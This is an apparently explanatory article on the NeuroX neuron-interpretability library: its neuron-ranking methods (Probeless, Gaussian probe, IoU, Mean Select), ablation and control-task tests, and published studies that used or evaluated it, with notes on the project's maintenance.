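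Suppose neuron 5 is the best at identifying nouns, neuron 6 is nearly a copy of it, and neuron 7 is weaker but responds to nouns that neuron 5 misses. The Gaussian probe would probably choose neuron 5 and then neuron 7, whereas Probeless would rank neuron 6 second.

The code has to fit the distributions only once, but the search is still slow. Choosing 50 of the 768 neurons in one BERT-base layer means testing 37,175 sets. NeuroX's documentation advises asking for fewer than 400 neurons.

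The method also assumes that a neuron's activations for each label follow a bell curve. If a neuron has high activations on plural nouns and low ones on singular nouns, its activations on nouns have two peaks, which a single bell curve describes poorly. The search never removes a neuron once chosen, so it can miss two neurons that work well only together. The code also scores neurons on the data it used to fit the distributions, which can make later additions look more useful than they are.

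### Mean Select

Fan and colleagues proposed Mean Select in an appendix, as an example of how to test a new method. It divides the difference between two means by the neuron's range on the concept's words:

$$R(n,C)=\frac{\mu(C)-\mu(\hat C)}{n_{\max}-n_{\min}}$$

Here $\mu(C)$ is the neuron's mean activation on the concept's words, and $\mu(\hat C)$ is its mean on other words. $n_{\max}$ and $n_{\min}$ are its highest and lowest activations on the concept's words. Suppose two neurons both average 0.9 on nouns and 0.1 on other words. If one ranges from 0.5 to 1.3 on nouns, its score is 0.8/0.8 = 1. If the other ranges from −3 to 5, its score is 0.8/8 = 0.1. With these two labels, Probeless would give both neurons the same score.

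Dividing by the range also removes the effect of a neuron's overall scale. However, the range depends on only two words, so one unusual noun can sharply lower a neuron's score. As with IoU, the sign matters, so neurons that mark a concept with low values rank at the bottom.

The 2023 library paper by Dalvi and colleagues lists Mean Select among the methods that NeuroX implements, but the NeuroX documentation has no module for it. The formula is short enough for users to implement themselves.

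### Ablating saved activations

NeuroX ablates neurons by either dropping their columns from the table of saved activations or filling those columns with zeros. Dropping columns changes the size of the table, so the user has to train a new probe, but with zeros the user can run the old probe again. The 2018 experiments used both tests.

Neither test runs the language model. If accuracy on past-tense verbs drops from 95% to 80%, the probe has lost information it was using, but the test doesn't show whether BERT's own predictions depend on those neurons. Bau and colleagues, by contrast, ablated neurons in a translation model as it ran and measured the damage to the translation.

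The two kinds of ablation also affect later layers differently. If a user zeroes a layer 3 neuron in a running model, the change passes through layer 4 and every layer above it. Zeroing the neuron in the saved table leaves the layer 4 columns unchanged, so a probe with access to all the layers may still find in layer 4 the information removed from layer 3.

Results from the old probe are harder to interpret because zero may be an unusual value for a neuron. If a neuron averages 2.0 and its weight for "noun" is 0.5, setting it to zero lowers the noun score by 1 on average. Some of the lost accuracy may come from this shift rather than from missing information. A new probe can adjust to the remaining neurons, so it is a better test of what information they contain.

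Users have to write their own code to ablate neurons in the model itself. Antverg and Belinkov did this with multilingual BERT. In most of their tests, they could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero without changing the model's error rate.

### Control tasks

A probe can be accurate because it has memorized which label goes with each word. For example, if "supported" is always a past-tense verb in the training text, the probe can learn to recognize the word from its activations and assign that label, whether or not the model represents tense.

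A control task measures how well a probe can memorize a label for each word. NeuroX gives each distinct word a random label and uses the same label wherever the word occurs. "Committee" might always be a "verb", and "of" always a "noun". These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them well only by memorizing them. By default, the code draws the labels in the same proportions as the real ones and treats "The" and "the" as different words. Users can instead make the labels equally likely or have the code ignore case.

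The user trains the same kind of probe on the control labels and compares the results. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real labels}-\text{accuracy on control labels}$$

Suppose one probe scores 96% on the real labels and 90% on the control labels, and another scores 94% and 65%. The first is more accurate, but its selectivity is 6 points, while the second's is 29. The second probe's accuracy is therefore better evidence that the activations contain the concept. Antverg and Belinkov found that the Gaussian probe was less selective than the linear one once it had enough neurons.

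Fan and colleagues trained probes on small sets of BERT neurons to tell one part of speech from other words, with equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right half the time. Average accuracy was 92% with 100 randomly chosen neurons, compared with 95% to 98% with 100 neurons chosen by one of four ranking methods.

Fan and colleagues attribute the high score of the random neurons to memorization. Redundancy could also explain it, since many BERT neurons carry overlapping information and a random 100 may contain a good deal of information about parts of speech. Running a control task on the same random neurons would help distinguish the two explanations.

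Selectivity is especially important for concepts the library labels automatically. As in a control task, a word gets the same label in every sentence, so a probe can reach high accuracy by memorizing the words in its training text.

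## Who has used NeuroX, and how reliable its rankings are

Two groups outside the project describe in detail how they used NeuroX. One used its rankings to choose neurons to delete from language models, and the other looked for important neurons in models of computer code.

### Deleting the neurons for place names

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested whether a model can recover a concept after researchers delete the neurons that carry it. They used GPT-2 and two smaller transformers, DistilBERT and DistilGPT2, and proceeded as follows:

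1. Train each model to find the names of people, places and organizations in news text.
2. Extract the activations with NeuroX and rank all the neurons for the concept "location" with its Probeless code.
3. Prune the top half of the neurons by setting their weights to zero.
4. Retrain the model for eight epochs (passes through the training data). Along the way, use NeuroX to rank the neurons again and to list the words on which they are most active.

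The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of real names the model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. They cover all types of names and are averages of three runs.

| Model and neurons pruned | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, top half | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, top half | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
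| DistilGPT2, random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

The models recovered quickly, and the concept moved to earlier layers. In DistilBERT, layer 6's share of the neurons in the top half of the location ranking fell from 22% before pruning to 9% after retraining, adjusted for the number of neurons left in each layer. Layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%.

Lo and colleagues take DistilBERT's collapse as confirmation that they had removed the neurons it relied on most, but deleting any half of the network might have the same effect. They report a random baseline only for DistilGPT2, where random pruning did over four times as much damage as pruning the half that Probeless ranked highest. Probeless had therefore not found the neurons that mattered most for recognizing names in that model. The damage in DistilBERT also extended beyond place names. In single runs, F1 fell from 0.959 to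 0.049 on place names and from 0.936 to 0.028 on all names.

The choice of ranking method probably doesn't explain this. Using NeuroX's linear probe instead of Probeless changed the researchers' numbers by less than 1%. Their main finding, that models recover, also depends little on the ranking, because DistilGPT2 recovered from random pruning too.

They also conclude that neurons take on the deleted concept while keeping their old ones. One DistilBERT neuron was most active on words such as "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian" before pruning, and on "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic" after retraining. Five words per neuron is weak evidence, especially since NeuroX's scoring can favor rare words and one of the words from before pruning, "Egyptian", already related to a place.

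### Finding neurons in models of code

In *Redundancy and Concept Analysis for Code-trained Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Hu and colleagues used NeuroX to train probes, rank neurons and display activations. They studied BERT, RoBERTa and five models trained on code, including CodeBERT, on four tasks: labeling the parts of a Java program, detecting defects, detecting duplicate code and matching code to search queries.

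Their Java experiment shows why control tasks matter. A probe on CodeBERT labeled 99% of tokens correctly, but it also scored 77% on random labels. Symbols such as "=" always have the same label and appear in both the training and test data, so the probe could memorize them. The researchers removed these symbols and kept six harder categories, such as identifiers (names of variables and methods), strings and numbers. Accuracy fell to 86% on the real labels and 15% on the random ones, which raised selectivity from 22 to 71 points.

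Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of neurons are redundant for the tasks studied. The Java results support this best. The probe's accuracy was 88.6% with all 9,984 of CodeBERT's neurons and 90.1% with 299 neurons from layers 0 to 2.

The evidence from other tasks is weaker. Code search had two labels, and probes with all the neurons scored between 47% and 54%, about as well as guessing if the labels were balanced, so keeping that score with fewer neurons is little evidence of redundancy. On defect detection, which also had two labels, RoBERTa's probe scored 48% with all neurons and 57% with nine, which suggests that the full probe had trained badly. As in the 2020 redundancy study, the researchers removed neurons only from the probe's input, not from the model.

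The displays showed clear patterns for some neurons. The top words for one neuron in layer 5 of CodeGPT-Python were all numbers (79, 104, 78, 118 and 99). Another neuron, in layer 0 of CodeBERT, had positive activations on numbers and negative ones on identifiers. Because NeuroX's IoU function looks for high positive values, it could link that neuron to numbers but not to identifiers.

### Use by the project's own circle

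According to the 2023 paper by Dalvi and colleagues, two of the group's other tools, ConceptX and NxPlain, also use NeuroX. Both look for concepts in a model's activations without a preset list of labels, so they probably depend more on NeuroX's extraction code than on its rankings. QCRI's list of the project's publications also includes a 2024 study by Shammur Absar Chowdhury, Nadir Durrani and Ahmed Ali of what layers and neurons in speech models encode about the speaker, the language and the recording channel.

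Citations are a poor measure of how widely NeuroX is used, because researchers often cite a tool as related work without running it. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), for example, cites the 2019 demo paper, but that alone doesn't show that NeuroX was used in the study.

### Separating a good ranking from a good probe

Researchers usually test a ranking by training a probe on the top neurons and measuring its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov pointed out that high accuracy can come from well-chosen neurons or from a probe that does well with almost any neurons.

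To separate the two, they ranked neurons with the linear, Gaussian and Probeless methods, then added the reverse of each ranking and a random order. They tested every ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian probe. They did this for 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer in multilingual BERT, covering nine languages.

In almost half of the combinations, the top neurons did better than random ones, and random ones did better than the bottom neurons, whichever probe the researchers used. In the others, the probe could matter more than the ranking. For parts of speech in Hindi, for example, the Gaussian probe with random or even bottom-ranked neurons eventually did better than the linear probe with its own top neurons. For animacy in Russian (whether a noun refers to something living), the Gaussian probe failed, and the linear probe did better even though its neurons were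 poor. If researchers had used a different probe for each ranking method, they could easily have attributed the better result to the ranking in both cases.

Antverg and Belinkov then compared rankings using the same probe. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian method's ranking than with its own when the sets of neurons were small, but its own ranking was better for larger sets. Probeless usually came third.

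These tests used a slightly different linear ranking from the one in NeuroX. In *Are All Neurons Created Equal?*, an earlier workshop version of the study, Antverg and Belinkov explain that they sorted neurons by their mean absolute weight over all labels because this worked better in early experiments. NeuroX's weight-mass procedure might therefore do somewhat worse.

### Which neurons the model uses

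Even a perfect test of what information a model encodes wouldn't show whether the model uses that information. Antverg and Belinkov therefore changed the values of neurons in multilingual BERT as it ran and looked at the words it produced.

Setting neurons to zero was uninformative. The model still worked with hundreds of a layer's 768 neurons set to zero, and with 600 to 700 set to zero it mostly produced meaningless punctuation. In some cases, zeroing the bottom-ranked neurons worked better than zeroing the top-ranked ones.

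Shifting neurons toward another label worked much better. To change a word from masculine to feminine, the researchers changed each selected neuron's activation $a_n$ to

$$a_n'=a_n+\alpha_n\left(\mu_{n,\text{feminine}}-\mu_{n,\text{masculine}}\right)$$

where the two $\mu$ values are the neuron's mean activations for each gender. The multiplier $\alpha_n$ was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and fell to 0 for the lowest-ranked one. If the top neuron averaged 0.2 on masculine words and 0.5 on feminine ones, its activation would rise by 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, far beyond the usual feminine value.

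A change counted as a success if the model produced another form of the same word with a different value for the property. For tense, changing "makes" to "made" was a success, but changing it to "prepared" was not. Shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 succeeded for 37% of words. In total, 49% of the model's predictions were wrong, so the other 12% were unwanted side effects. Setting the same number of neurons to zero produced errors on 1% of words and no successes.

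The table gives the success rate at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons in parentheses.

| Property and layer | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, layer 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English tense, layer 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| English tense, layer 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number, layer 2 | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
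| Spanish number, layer 7 | 26% (50) | 20% (40) | 25% (30) |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish gender, layer 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| Spanish gender, layer 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless is best at finding neurons the model uses. It had the highest success rate in five of these nine cases and the linear ranking in the other four, but Probeless never needed more neurons than the other rankings. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, Probeless and the linear ranking did about equally well. The Gaussian ranking, which was best for small sets in the probe tests, did worst here in most cases. This is good evidence that the information neurons encode differs from the information the model uses.

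The test may favor Probeless, though. When a property has two values, Probeless ranks neurons by the difference between their two means, and the formula above shifts neurons in proportion to the same difference. For a given number of neurons, Probeless therefore selects the ones that the test changes most. A comparison with shifts of equal size would be fairer.

The input also contained every word in full, so the model only had to reproduce each word. The neurons that matter for this may not be the ones it uses to predict a missing word from context.

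### Comparing the methods by vote

Nobody knows the correct list of neurons for a concept, so Fan and colleagues measured how much the methods agree with each other. They hypothesized that neurons chosen by several methods are more informative.

They compared six methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. Three were linear probes: Lasso, with only the λ₁ penalty; Ridge, with only the λ₂ penalty; and Linguistic Correlation Analysis, with both. The others were Probeless, IoU and the Gaussian probe. The concepts were parts of speech, semantic tags and phrase types. For each concept, they took each method's top 10, 30 and 50 neurons within a layer.

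The overlap between the neuron sets $S_A$ and $S_B$ that two methods choose is

$$o(A,B)=\frac{|S_A\cap S_B|}{|S_A\cup S_B|}$$

If two methods choose ten neurons each and have six in common, they name 14 different neurons and the overlap is 6/14 = 0.43. A method's AvgOverlap is its average overlap with the other methods. NeuronVote also takes order into account. It combines the methods' rankings into one list, giving more points to neurons near the top, and measures each method's overlap with that list. The results for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over layers 1, 6 and 12, were:

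| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Linguistic Correlation Analysis | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random neurons | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Only the pairs of methods that agree most reach the overlap of over 60% reported in the paper's abstract. Probeless and Linguistic Correlation Analysis overlapped by 66% in BERT's layer 1, and Linguistic Correlation Analysis and Lasso by up to 64%. Ridge never overlapped with another method by more than 29%, and Probeless and IoU overlapped by at most 30%.

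Fan and colleagues call Probeless the most consistent method. It had the highest NeuronVote score on parts of speech in eight of nine combinations of model and layer. The exception was BERT's layer 1, where Linguistic Correlation Analysis scored 0.501 and Probeless scored 0.497.

Two of the linear probes did worst on the last layer. Between BERT's layers 6 and 12, the NeuronVote score of Linguistic Correlation Analysis fell from 0.544 to 0.391, and Lasso's fell by a similar amount. Probeless fell only from 0.550 to 0.515. The researchers attribute this to high correlation among neurons in the last layer. A λ₁ penalty does not favor sharing weight among highly correlated neurons, so the probe may pick one of them almost arbitrarily, while Probeless scores each neuron separately and gives them similar ranks.

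### Whether agreement shows correctness

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods can form a "lobby", raising one another's scores and lowering those of an unusual method. Their own comparison has this problem to some extent, since three of the six methods are linear probes that differ only in their penalties.

Probeless's agreement with two linear probes is more impressive because Probeless isn't a linear probe itself. But the methods may share a bias, since Probeless and the penalties in linear probes both tend to favor neurons with large activations. Rescaling all neurons to the same range before ranking them would show how much the methods still agree.

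The Gaussian probe's low score is an even better reason to be cautious about judging rankings by a vote among methods. This probe tends to skip neurons that are near-copies of others, so its list should differ from the other lists even when it is good. In Antverg and Belinkov's tests, a vote would have rejected the small sets chosen by the Gaussian method, even though they gave the linear probe better accuracy than the linear probe's own choices.

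Agreement between these methods helps identify neurons whose selection doesn't depend on one algorithm's quirks. It can't show that a model uses those neurons, because all six methods rely on activations and labels, and Fan and colleagues did not change any neurons in a running model.

### The developers' reply on faithfulness

An interpretation is faithful if it reflects what the model relies on to make its predictions. In the 2023 paper, Dalvi and colleagues concede that most methods in NeuroX are based on correlations between neurons and the input, and that this raises doubts about faithfulness. They attribute this weakness to the research methods rather than the software.

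This argument is right about the ranking formulas, which would have the same weakness in any software, but it is less convincing about the toolkit as a whole. Researchers already had ways to test faithfulness by 2023. Bau and colleagues had changed neurons in running translation models, and the 2019 version of NeuroX let users do the same through a graphical interface. Users of the library have to run this test themselves, and Lo and colleagues wrote their own code to prune their models.

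### Upkeep

Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani reported more than 10,000 installs of NeuroX in their 2023 conference poster, *An open-source library for neuron interpretation*. Recent activity is much lower. As of February 2026, the package had 28 downloads in the previous month from PyPI, the main site for Python packages, not counting people who copied the code from its repository. Nobody had proposed a change to the code in the previous year. The repository had 103 stars (bookmarks by users), 26 copies made by other developers and 22 open issues.

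The *fdalvi/NeuroX* page on Good First Issue, a site that tracks open-source projects, lists the last code change as October 4, 2023. The project depends heavily on Fahim Dalvi, who made 123 of its 132 recorded changes.

As of late November 2026, the latest NeuroX release on PyPI was version 1.0.9, which dates from about 2022, before the 2023 paper. Its description mentions linear probes and Linguistic Correlation Analysis but not Probeless, IoU, the Gaussian probe or Mean Select. This suggests that the release lacks those four methods but doesn't prove it, because the repository's README is just as brief even though NeuroX's current documentation covers all of them except Mean Select. The 2023 paper's installation instructions use the PyPI version, but installing from the repository is the safer choice for anyone who needs Probeless, IoU or the Gaussian probe.

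The general approach is still current despite the low activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, counts probes among the field's most widely used tools. The NeuroX team has also continued to publish, although QCRI's list in November 2026 had only two papers from 2025 and none from 2026. One analyzes how concepts form in speech and text models, and the other compares the internals of language models to understand why their performance differs.
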